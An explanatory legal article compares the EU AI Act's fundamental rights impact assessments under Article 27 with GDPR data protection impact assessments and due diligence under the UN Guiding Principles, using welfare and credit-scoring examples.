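# Fundamental rights impact assessments under the EU AI Act compared with human rights due diligence

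## What does Article 27 require, of whom, and from when?

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires certain organisations in the EU to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk AI system. The duty applies from 2 December 2027. Human rights due diligence is an older and broader practice in which a company continually identifies how its activities and business relationships harm people, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and reports on them. Lawyers and companies often compare the two because both focus on harm to people rather than risk to the organisation.

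The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives separate duties to providers and deployers of AI. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If an insurer buys a pricing tool from a software company, the insurer is the deployer and the software company is the provider. An insurer that builds the tool for its own use is both.

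*AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline by the European Parliament's research service, divides the law into rules for AI systems, which depend on the systems' risks, and rules for general-purpose AI models, which depend on the models' capabilities. Article 27 is one of the rules for systems. A system is what an organisation uses, such as a loan-scoring tool, and it may or may not contain a general-purpose model. These models, which include large language models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build them into many different systems.

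A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers systems that are safety components of certain regulated products, or are themselves such products, as some medical devices are. Article 6(2) covers systems with a use listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A provider may conclude under Article 6(3) that a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion, and the system is then exempt from the high-risk rules, including Article 27. An Annex III system that profiles people always remains high-risk, so this exemption is unavailable for most credit scoring.

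The rights at stake are those in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has been binding since 2009. They include privacy, the protection of personal data, non-discrimination, social security and an effective remedy before a court. The Charter addresses the EU's institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. Article 27 goes beyond these usual addressees when it requires a private bank to examine effects on Charter rights.

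Human rights due diligence comes mainly from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs), 31 legally non-binding principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They have three pillars: the duty of states to protect human rights, the responsibility of companies to respect them, and access to remedy for people whose rights a company has harmed. Under the second pillar, every company should carry out due diligence, whatever its size or sector. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note of advice for researchers in EU-funded programmes, traces the idea of impact assessment from the UNGPs to the AI Act.

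### Who has to carry out an assessment

Whether a deployer must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) depends on the system and on who is using it. The European Commission publishes the text of this duty in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*. Paragraphs 1 to 3 have not changed since legislators adopted them in 2024.

Article 27 applies only to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only as regulated products. It also excludes systems in the annex's second area, critical infrastructure, which are safety components in the running of road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

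Bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services must carry out a FRIA for any of the remaining uses in Annex III. The Act defines neither term. Recital 96, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of areas where private entities provide public services. The duty can therefore cover a private clinic or a housing association, but the examples leave the limits of the category unclear.

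Any deployer, including a bank, lender or insurer, must carry out a FRIA for two uses listed in Annex III. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers systems used for risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.

Most private employers do not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Software that filters job applications or evaluates staff is high-risk under Annex III, so an employer that uses it must arrange human oversight and tell the workers concerned, but it must carry out a FRIA only if it also provides a public service. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring FRIAs from nearly all deployers of Annex III systems. The table shows how the final wording applies to some ordinary cases.

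| Deployer and use | FRIA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| City welfare office assessing benefit claims | Yes | Public body; Annex III, point 5(a) |
| Ministry filtering job applications | Yes | Public body; point 4 |
| Supermarket chain filtering job applications | No | High-risk, but a private deployer with no public service |
| Bank scoring loan applicants | Yes | Point 5(b) covers every deployer |
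| Bank detecting payment fraud | No | Point 5(b) leaves out fraud detection |
| Insurer pricing individual health cover | Yes | Point 5(c) covers every deployer |
| Insurer pricing motor cover | No | Not a use in Annex III |
| Public water company using AI as a safety component in water supply | No | Article 27 excepts critical infrastructure |
| Public hospital using an AI diagnostic device | No | High-risk as a product, under Article 6(1) |

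A supermarket and a ministry may run identical software on similar applicants, but Article 27 treats them differently because of their status as deployers, regardless of how severe the possible harm is.

### What the assessment must contain

Article 27(1) lists six elements of the assessment, (a) to (f). A city welfare office that buys a system to assess benefit claims can illustrate them.

Element (a) is a description of the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the provider's intended purpose. The office has to set out at what stage the system scores a claim, which officials see the score and what they do with it. A general account of the software would not be enough, because the same score has different effects when it sorts a queue and when it stops a payment.

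Under element (b), the office describes the period over which it intends to use the system, and how often. This gives a measure of people's exposure, since a system that scores each claim once, on arrival, affects people differently from one that rescores every recipient each month.

Element (c) requires the assessment to list the categories of people and groups whom the use is likely to affect in the specific context. This wording covers more than the people whose data the office enters. Children and partners in a claimant's household lose income when the payment stops, so they belong in the list.

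Element (d), the most important, requires the deployer to identify the specific risks of harm to the people named under (c), taking into account the information that the provider must supply under Article 13. This information comes with the instructions for use and covers the system's accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger fundamental rights and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. If the provider reports more errors for claimants with irregular earnings, the office has to work out what those errors would mean for its own claimants, such as a delayed payment, a wrongful demand for repayment or an accusation of fraud. Deployers can seldom test the system themselves, so they will have trouble doing this well if the provider gives them little information.

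None of the six elements mentions a specific Charter right. The term "fundamental rights" appears in the opening sentence of the paragraph, while the list refers to risks of harm. The list also does not require the deployer to grade risks by likelihood or severity, or to weigh an interference with a right against the aim it serves. A deployer could claim to have covered element (d) with either a careful review of each Charter right or a hasty page on inaccurate scores.

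Element (e) is a description of how the deployer will implement human oversight, according to the instructions for use. For the welfare office, this means saying which officials can overrule the system, what training they have and how much time they get for each case. Only the deployer can say whether its staff will be able to use the means of oversight that the provider has designed.

The last element, (f), covers the measures to be taken if the risks materialise, including arrangements for internal governance and complaints. The office might plan to suspend the system when wrongful refusals exceed a set number, and name the official who decides. Element (f) does not expressly require the deployer to reduce the risks beforehand, and it sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon the planned use. Other law, such as the ban on discrimination, may still forbid that use.

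### First use, updates and notification

The duty applies to the first use of the system, so the deployer has to finish the assessment before using it. In "similar cases", which the Act does not define, the deployer may rely on a FRIA that someone has already carried out or on an existing impact assessment by the provider. Municipalities that use the same software therefore don't each have to start from nothing. They can rely on a provider's assessment only to a limited extent, however, because elements (a) to (c) depend on the deployer's own processes and the people it serves, and a provider knows little about either.

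Article 27 sets no fixed date for review after the first use. If the deployer itself considers that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date, it must take the necessary steps to update the information. A welfare office that extends the system from new claims to existing recipients should notice that (b) and (c) have changed, but it could miss a slow decline in accuracy if it isn't checking for one.

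After performing the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit a completed template. This authority enforces the Act's rules on AI systems and, for a bank or insurer, will normally be the financial supervisor. The deployer need not wait for approval, and Article 27 sets no deadline for the authority to reply.

Deployers may be exempt from the duty to notify in one case. Under Article 46(1), an authority may allow a high-risk system into use before the usual conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. Deployers must still carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment.

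Article 27 does not require deployers to publish the assessment. Public authorities must, however, enter a summary of the findings in the EU's database of high-risk systems, except in law enforcement, migration and border control. Article 77, in the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, also allows equality bodies and other national authorities that protect fundamental rights to ask the market surveillance authority for documents that the Act requires, if they need them for their mandates. If necessary, the market surveillance authority must obtain the documents from the deployer without undue delay.

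### When the duty applies

Article 27 was to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (the 2026 amending regulation), moved the date to 2 December 2027 for all systems classed as high-risk under Annex III. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old date. It also rewrote Article 27(4) so that a deployer can now reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky processing of personal data.

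The legislators gave their reasons for the delay in recital 40 of the regulation. Technical standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and member states were late in setting up their national authorities. Keeping the original date would have risked a significant increase in compliance costs. This reasoning fits providers better than deployers. Technical standards mainly help a provider show that its product meets the Act's requirements, and a welfare office does not need one to describe its own procedures. Deployers instead lacked an authority to notify and a template to submit. The Commission did not publish even a draft of the template until November 2026.

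Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of systems already on the market by December 2027 only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. A bank that has been scoring customers with the same system since 2025 would therefore not have to carry out a FRIA, even after that date, until someone significantly changes the system's design.

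Recital 39 widens the exemption by tying it to the date when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market or went into service there. Later units share the grace period as long as the design stays the same. On a plain reading, a lender that starts using a scoring product in 2029 that was first sold in 2027 would not have to carry out an FRIA either, even though it has never used the product before. A court might read the recital more narrowly for deployers, since it is mainly about providers and their conformity assessments, but the text of Article 111(2) gives little support for that reading.

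Under Article 111(2), providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. This deadline fits awkwardly with Article 27, which ties the FRIA to first use, because by 2030 an authority may have used its system for years. The sensible reading is that the authority must then assess the system late, since the deadline would otherwise have no effect on this duty. No such deadline applies to systems intended for banks, insurers and other private deployers, so their older systems can stay outside Article 27 as long as the design does not change.

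### The draft template

The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, must also write the template for the FRIA. Mantelero (2024) proposed key elements for a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. The European Commission released the official draft on 16 November 2026 with *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The AI Office prepared the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the EU's advisory body on the Charter.

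The draft template is a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27(1). Article 27(5) presents the template as an aid to deployers, but Article 27(3) requires them to submit it, and the European Commission confirms that they will need to use the final version both to prepare the FRIA and to notify the results. Where the six elements in Article 27(1) allow a brief answer, the template's questions will therefore determine how much detail deployers must provide. After adoption, the Commission will also offer the template as an automated tool on its online information platform.

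A draft explanatory notice accompanies the questionnaire and gives guidance on which deployers must carry out a FRIA, when they must do so, and how the duty relates to the obligations of the system's provider. The Act has little detail on these points, especially on which organisations count as "private entities providing public services" and how far a deployer may rely on its provider's work.

The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also asked deployers willing to try the template on one of their own systems to volunteer by 4 December 2026. If too many volunteered, it planned to select a balanced mix of areas of use, types and sizes of deployer, and member states. The consultation closes ten and a half months before the duty begins to apply, and deployers will need the final form some time before then to complete it by the first day.

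## How does it relate to the GDPR's data protection impact assessment?

Many deployers that will have to carry out a FRIA already carry out a similar assessment. Since 2018, Article 35 of the GDPR has required a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A bank that uses a bought-in tool to score its customers is normally both the controller under the GDPR and the deployer under the AI Act, so it will have to do both assessments for the same tool.

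### What a DPIA requires

Article 35(3) requires a DPIA in three cases. The first is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Credit scoring and the automated assessment of benefit claims will usually qualify. The other two are large-scale processing of sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. National data protection authorities also publish lists of other kinds of processing that need a DPIA.

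Under Article 35(7), the document must contain at least:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects, meaning the people whose data the controller processes;
- the measures planned to address those risks, including safeguards and security.

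Article 27 of the AI Act has no equivalent to the DPIA's test of necessity and proportionality. A city welfare office must use its DPIA to justify scoring claimants at all and to consider whether it could manage with less data, but in its FRIA it can take the decision to use the system as given and describe what may go wrong.

Article 35(9) also requires the controller to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", without prejudice to commercial or public interests or the security of the processing. Controllers have wide discretion to decide that consultation is not appropriate. Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anyone, although recital 96 suggests that they could involve representatives of affected groups.

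If the DPIA shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing starts. If the authority thinks the processing would break the GDPR, it must give written advice within eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases. It can also use its other powers, such as banning the processing.

### Where the two assessments differ

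| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Processing of personal data likely to pose a high risk | First use of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Who must act | Any controller | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and all deployers for credit scoring and life and health insurance |
| Whose rights | Data subjects | Anyone whom the use is likely to affect |
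| Who receives the result | Nobody, unless a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority, in almost every case |
| If the result is bad | Consultation before processing starts | No consequence in Article 27 |

The DPIA requirement covers many organisations that Article 27 does not. A supermarket chain that uses software to filter job applications does not need a FRIA, but it will usually need a DPIA, because it profiles applicants and uses the results to decide their prospects. Most private employers are therefore legally required to do only the DPIA.

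The last two rows of the table show that the AI Act is stricter than the GDPR about notifying authorities but more lenient about first use. A market surveillance authority is told about nearly every FRIA, whereas a data protection authority normally hears only about DPIAs that find a high risk remaining after mitigation. But Article 27 has no equivalent of the GDPR's prior consultation, so even a FRIA that finds serious risks does not delay the system's first use.

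Article 26(5) of the AI Act fills part of this gap. A deployer with reason to think that a system, used according to its instructions, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend the use. But the deployer decides for itself whether its findings meet this threshold, and the article provides no procedure for getting an answer before first use. The GDPR provides a stronger check when the harm comes from processing personal data.

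### Did the 2026 amendment change the substance?

The original Article 27(4) provided that if a deployer's DPIA already met some of the obligations in Article 27, the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA. This could mean either that the FRIA only had to add what was missing or that the deployer had to produce a second full document. Under the new wording, published on EUR-Lex, the deployer "may" cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA or copy them in. Article 27(5) now requires the AI Office's template to allow for both options.

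The EU's data protection bodies had not seen this change when they gave their joint opinion on 20 January 2026, because the Commission's proposal left Article 27(4) unchanged. The new paragraph appears in the report that the European Parliament's committees adopted on 18 March, according to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The committees wanted to require deployers to reuse their DPIA ("shall"), but the final text made this optional.

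The press release from the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) summarizes the opinion without mentioning FRIAs. It states the general principle that administrative simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

On its wording, the new paragraph is consistent with that principle, and the amendment is best read as a change to the paperwork. A deployer can reuse a section of the DPIA only if that section already meets an obligation in Article 27, and all six elements of Article 27(1) and the duty to notify still apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also restates that, apart from two specific exceptions, the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, so the deployer must still carry out a complete DPIA.

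The change in wording could still affect the substance in practice. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of European Digital Rights and eight other campaign groups, accepts cross-references where the DPIA really covers the same issue. The groups worry that deployers will assert that the DPIA covers everything and never assess the rest. The old verb gave some protection against this, since a document made up entirely of references to a DPIA would hardly "complement" it. None of the regulation's 47 recitals explains why the legislators dropped the word.

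The European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL), which also signed the joint position, is less concerned about this point in *AI Omnibus* (2026). During the negotiations, DPIAs risked in effect replacing FRIAs, and some in industry wanted to remove FRIAs altogether. ECNL welcomes the outcome compared with those alternatives, and had already recommended cross-references in its guide to FRIAs.

The two options in the new paragraph also differ in practice. Controllers do not routinely file their DPIAs with anyone, so a market surveillance authority that receives only a cross-reference will have to ask for the DPIA itself. Copying an excerpt into the FRIA avoids that step.

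### One document for both

The two assessments draw on much of the same information. Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to use the information that the provider supplies under Article 13, such as error rates and known risks, when they carry out a DPIA. This helps controllers, who have often had to assess software without being able to examine how it works, because the GDPR puts duties on those who process personal data and a company that only sells software may not process any. Article 26(9) also covers deployers that are exempt from Article 27, so the supermarket should consult the provider's accuracy figures when it assesses its recruitment software.

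The Catalan Data Protection Authority's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* shows how an organisation can combine the two assessments. It begins with a shared description of the project, covering the personal data, the processing operations, the AI system and the actors involved. Early on, the organisation considers whether the AI could affect third parties' rights as well as those of the individuals concerned, and whether less intrusive methods could achieve the same results. It then checks whether it needs a DPIA, a FRIA or both, and completes a separate part for each.

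The template sensibly shares only the description and the preliminary checks between the DPIA and the FRIA. The DPIA part covers the legal basis, data minimisation, storage, the opinion of data subjects and each of their rights under the GDPR, most of which does not belong in a FRIA. The FRIA part consists of a scoping questionnaire and a set of risk tables. A deployer that follows the template describes the system only once but still has to do two analyses.

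The authority has also published free software for the FRIA alone. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that version 1.0.0 came out on 7 October 2026 for Windows, macOS and Linux. The software takes the user through six steps, keeps the data on the user's computer, and exports the result as a PDF or Word file. The authority presented the underlying model to the Catalan parliament in January 2025, after trying it on four real cases. Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using the model as a reference later that year. The software doesn't replace the AI Office's template, but an organisation could use it now to prepare its answers.

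### Mantelero's method, step by step

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, led the working group behind the Catalan model. In his 2024 article, he called the design of models for assessing risks to fundamental rights the "elephant in the room" of the AI Act, because the law requires an assessment but provides no method. His May 2026 research ethics note for the European Commission sets out a method, though he and the Commission state that the note is not official guidance. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, points out that the note does not account for the 2026 amendments.

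The assessor starts by describing the system and its context, and identifies the rights that it may affect. An annex to the note helps with this by giving examples from 35 articles of the Charter. The assessor then rates four things for each right, on a scale of low, medium, high and very high:

1. Probability: how likely the harm is.
2. Exposure: how many of the people concerned it could reach.
3. Gravity: how bad it would be for them.
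4. Effort: how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.

In the Catalan template, one table combines probability and exposure into the likelihood of harm, and another combines gravity and effort into its severity. A third table combines likelihood and severity into an overall risk level for the right being assessed. The assessor then chooses measures to reduce the risk and rates it again to find the residual risk.

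The assessor never averages the results across rights or combines them into a single score. The four levels only rank the risks, so the step from low to medium may not be as large as the step from high to very high, but an average would treat the two steps as equal. An average would also let a low risk to one right hide a high risk to another, even though the low risk does not help the people who suffer the other harm.

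The method still relies on judgement. Two assessors can disagree on whether the same system's exposure is medium or high, and the tables will carry that disagreement into the result. The Catalan authority likewise says that its software's results depend on what the organisation enters. However, the ratings record each judgement, so a regulator or a colleague can see which one to dispute.

### A right that a DPIA would tend to miss

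Suppose the welfare office's system flags claims from people with irregular earnings, and the office withholds payment for six weeks while an official checks each one. The data is accurate and secure, the office has a legal basis for using it, and a human makes the final decision. A DPIA that focuses on those points would find little wrong.

The six weeks without money also threaten another right, the entitlement to social security and social assistance in Article 34 of the Charter. The office might rate the probability as high, because most flagged claims turn out to be sound, and the exposure as medium, because only some claimants have irregular earnings. Gravity is high because households may miss their rent, and effort is high because paying the benefit arrears later does not undo an eviction. If the tables yield a high overall risk for this right and a low one for data protection, the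 office keeps the high rating under Mantelero's method, whereas an average would suggest a medium risk and perhaps no need to act.

The obvious remedy is to keep paying claimants during the check. That would lower the gravity, and the office could then rate the right again. It would not change how the office handles data, so someone looking for data protection measures might never think of it.

A thorough DPIA could still identify the harm to claimants, because Article 35 refers to their "rights and freedoms" in general. It is less likely to identify the harm to a partner or child whose data the office does not process. Article 35(7) requires an assessment of the risks to data subjects, and mentions other people only in relation to the measures for addressing those risks.

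### Do assessors look beyond data protection?

In principle, then, a DPIA should already cover more than privacy, but the evidence suggests that it seldom does so in depth. Rijo reports that Mantelero's note draws on an analysis of DPIA practice and finds that assessors pay limited attention to rights other than data protection. The note's explanation is that assessors justify their final decision in data protection categories even when another right is at stake, which obscures how they weighed that right. In the welfare example, the office might record the six-week delay under "accuracy" or "human review", and readers of the DPIA would not learn that families had gone without income.

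EDRi and its partners go further and say that the vast majority of controllers prioritise data security. ECNL likewise says that DPIAs are not comprehensive in practice. These are campaign groups defending the FRIA, and they give no figures. Mantelero also has an interest, because he designed an alternative. Outsiders would struggle to check any of these claims because, as ECNL notes, organisations do not publish their DPIAs.

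The Catalan authority's own *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* fits the pattern. Its DPIA part has about two pages on risks to people and about eighteen on data security risks. Page counts are a crude measure, and security controls need long lists, but an official who works through that part will still spend far more time on leaks and breaches than on how the system's decisions affect people. A deployer that fills its FRIA with excerpts from such a DPIA will carry over the same imbalance.

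## How does it differ from due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles?

A FRIA is closer to human rights due diligence than to a DPIA, because a FRIA and due diligence both start from harm to people, while a DPIA starts from the processing of data. Principles 17 to 21 of the UNGPs set out the steps of due diligence, and the UN's accompanying commentary explains how companies should apply each one.

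This section uses the example of a bank that buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. The system treats a short credit history as a sign of risk, so it rejects many recent immigrants who would have repaid. Suppose a tenth of creditworthy applicants are recent immigrants, and the system rejects 20 per cent of them but 5 per cent of creditworthy applicants overall. It then rejects just over 3 per cent of the others, a difference the bank will miss if it looks only at the average.

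### The steps of due diligence

Principle 17 describes a continuing process that covers both actual and potential harm. The company should start as early as possible, because the terms of a contract can raise or lower the risk. Our bank would therefore ask for error rates by group while still negotiating, and insist on a right to test the system and have it corrected.

Under Principle 18, the company assesses how its activities and business relationships affect specific people in a specific context. It should draw on human rights expertise, consult the people who may be harmed, and give special attention to groups at greater risk of marginalisation. It should repeat the assessment before major decisions, when circumstances change, and periodically throughout the activity.

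Under Principle 19, companies should act on the findings. Someone at the right level must be responsible, with a budget and a decision-making process that allow a response. In a bank, that person must be able to halt the use of the score, which the compliance officer who wrote the assessment usually can't do.

Under Principle 20, the company should track whether its response works, using suitable indicators and feedback from affected people. This is hard in lending because the bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so its default figures cannot reveal wrongful rejections. The bank would need other evidence, such as approval rates by group, complaints, and a sample of refusals rechecked by loan officers.

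Finally, under Principle 21, the company should be ready to explain publicly how it addresses its effects on human rights. It should report formally if its operations pose risks of severe harm.

### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. The table applies the UNGPs' distinctions to the scoring system.

| Involvement | Example | Expected action | Expected remedy |
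|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | The bank refuses loans because of the faulty score | Stop or prevent the harm | Provide it or cooperate in it |
| Contributes to the harm | The software company sells the faulty system | Stop its contribution and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm | Provide it or cooperate in it |
| Is directly linked to the harm through a business relationship | The bank finances another lender that uses the system | Use or build leverage, and consider ending the relationship if that fails | None required, though it may help |

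The bank decides who gets a loan, even if it buys the score from a software company. It would therefore be a poor reading of the Guiding Principles to say that the software company caused the harm and the bank is merely linked to it.

Leverage is the ability to change another organisation's harmful practices. A large bank has a lot of leverage over a supplier that needs its business, while a small lender has less but could join other customers in demanding a correction. If the bank has no reasonable alternative to a product it depends on, it may stay in the relationship for a time, but the more severe the harm, the sooner it should see a change. While it stays, it must be able to show what it is doing to reduce the harm.

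Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address every harm at once should begin with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. Severity depends on how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it affects (scope), and how far it can be undone (irremediable character). The bank might therefore correct its mortgage decisions before its overdraft decisions, because a family that loses a house to another buyer can't get it back.

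Mantelero's ratings of gravity, exposure and effort correspond closely to these criteria, although his method counts exposure towards the likelihood of harm. Principle 24 does not mention likelihood, but Article 3 of the AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability and severity of harm (see the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A deployer that identifies "risks" under Article 27 should therefore consider both probability and severity, even though that article's list mentions neither.

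### One system or the whole enterprise

The bank's FRIA covers its use of the scoring system. Due diligence also covers the bank's debt collection, its treatment of staff, the companies it finances, and the working conditions of anyone who labels data for its software supplier.

This breadth can delay the review of a particular system. According to the commentary on Principle 17, a company with a very large value chain may have to concentrate on the general areas where the risk is greatest. A bank could therefore in good faith put mining loans first and not examine its scoring software for years. Article 27, however, requires the bank to assess the software before first using it.

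FRIAs and due diligence also apply to different organisations. The supermarket that filters job applications should carry out due diligence, although it doesn't need a FRIA. The city welfare office must carry out a FRIA but isn't covered by Principle 17, which addresses only business enterprises.

The two lists of rights largely overlap. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should use at least the International Bill of Human Rights and the core labour standards of the International Labour Organization, whereas a FRIA refers to the Charter. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) counts 23 rights that the AI Act identifies and argues that the use of AI can affect others too. A deployer that checked only those 23 rights would do a narrower assessment than Principle 18 calls for, because the principle's commentary uses all internationally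 recognised human rights as the reference point.

The two processes differ in timing, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Article 27 sets no periodic review, but Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems while they use them. Banks can meet that requirement by following financial services rules on internal governance. The AI Act therefore provides for continuing attention, but it doesn't require the bank to keep asking the questions in the FRIA.

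Article 27 falls furthest short of the Guiding Principles on the duty to act. The bank could record in its FRIA that recent immigrants will probably face more wrongful refusals, name an officer to handle their complaints, and then switch the system on. That would satisfy the article's text, as the AI Act Service Desk publishes it. Under Principle 19, the bank would have to prevent the refusals, for example by having loan officers decide applications from people with short credit histories without seeing the score.

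ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is meant to close this gap through practice. The guide has five phases and is written mainly for public authorities. Its main principle is that a FRIA must inform the decision to deploy a system, not merely justify it afterwards. This good advice brings the FRIA close to Principle 19, but Article 27 contains no such rule. A regulator would therefore struggle to fault a deployer on that article alone for deploying a system despite what the assessment found.

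### Consultation, and what Parliament wanted

Principle 18 calls for "meaningful consultation" with groups that may be affected, suited to the company's size and the nature of its operations. The company should speak to people directly and allow for language and other barriers. If that is impossible, it should consult credible independent experts, including human rights defenders. The bank might meet immigrant associations and debt advisers, who would probably know about the short credit histories before statistical analysis revealed them.

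The AI Act's equivalent passage, on the European Commission's *Recital 96* page, is much weaker. Deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, where appropriate and particularly in the public sector. A recital helps courts interpret the articles but does not itself create a duty, so the bank can write its FRIA without talking to any applicants.

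On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted amendments that proposed a stricter rule. The new Article 29a would have come considerably closer to the UNGPs than the final text does. ECNL's *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023) welcomed that it covered companies as well as public institutions.

| Point | Parliament's Article 29a | Article 27 as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers covered | Nearly all deployers of Annex III systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers in credit scoring and life and health insurance |
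| Legality | Verify that the use complies with fundamental rights law | No such check |
| Reducing harm | Detailed plan to mitigate the harms identified | Measures to take if the risks materialise |
| No workable plan | Do not use the system; inform the provider and the authority | No rule |
| Affected groups | Involve representatives as far as possible and allow six weeks for replies; optional for small and medium-sized companies | No rule; recital 96 suggests it |
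| Published summary | Public authorities and the largest online platforms ("gatekeepers") | Public authorities |

Parliament's version would have barred the bank from using the system without a plan to reduce the wrongful refusals. The negotiators dropped this rule and the duty to involve affected groups, the parts of the proposal that most resembled Principles 18 and 19. Parliament's text was still no substitute for due diligence, because it also tied the assessment to the first use of a single system.

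### Who gets to see the results

Only public authorities, EU bodies and those acting on their behalf must file a summary of the FRIA in the EU database. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page shows that they must also enter a summary of any DPIA. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database confirm that other deployers do not have to register their use.

Some organisations that must carry out a FRIA therefore do not have to publish anything. A private clinic or housing association may count as a provider of public services under Article 27, but it need not publish unless it acts on an authority's behalf. Banks and insurers do not have to publish either. The exception for law enforcement, migration and border control also covers the DPIA summary, and the European Commission's *Article 49* page shows that the rest of the entry goes into a non-public section.

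Private companies should disclose more to the public under Principle 21 than the AI Act requires. The bank should publish enough for outsiders to judge whether its response to the wrongful refusals was adequate, without endangering anyone or breaching legitimate commercial confidentiality. But no authority checks whether the bank follows the principle, whereas the bank must send its FRIA to the market surveillance authority. The FRIA covers the particular system, so it is more useful to a supervisor than a public report, though an applicant would prefer the report.

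### Remedy for the rejected applicants

Under Principle 22, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. Remedies can include apologies, restitution, compensation and guarantees that the harm will not recur. The bank would look for the immigrants it had wrongly refused, reassess their applications and consider compensating those who had to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. It should do this even if none of them complained, because the duty arises once the bank identifies the harm.

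Under Principle 29, companies should also set up or join a grievance mechanism that people can use directly, without first going to court. Under Principle 31, people must know about the mechanism and trust it, the procedure should have indicative time limits, and complainants need fair access to information and advice. The company should also consult the intended users on its design and learn from patterns in the complaints. For example, if forty refused applicants all mention a short credit history, the bank has found a fault in the system that no single complaint would have proved.

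Article 27(1)(f) requires the bank to describe its arrangements for complaints but sets no standard for them, so an email address that an employee checks once a month might be enough. Recital 96 mentions "redress procedures" as an example of a useful measure, but the article does not require the bank to offer redress.

The AI Act gives applicants two further rights. Anyone with grounds to think an organisation has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces in its current form. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but it does not have to decide the applicant's case, and the article gives it no power to order the bank to grant a loan or pay compensation.

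Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Parliament's 2023 text included an earlier version of this right. The right applies to nearly all Annex III systems, including those used by deployers that do not have to carry out an FRIA.

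However, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, the article is likely to remain less important than the GDPR's right to an explanation. That seems especially likely for credit, because the EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 should matter more where an official or loan officer weighs the score along with other evidence.

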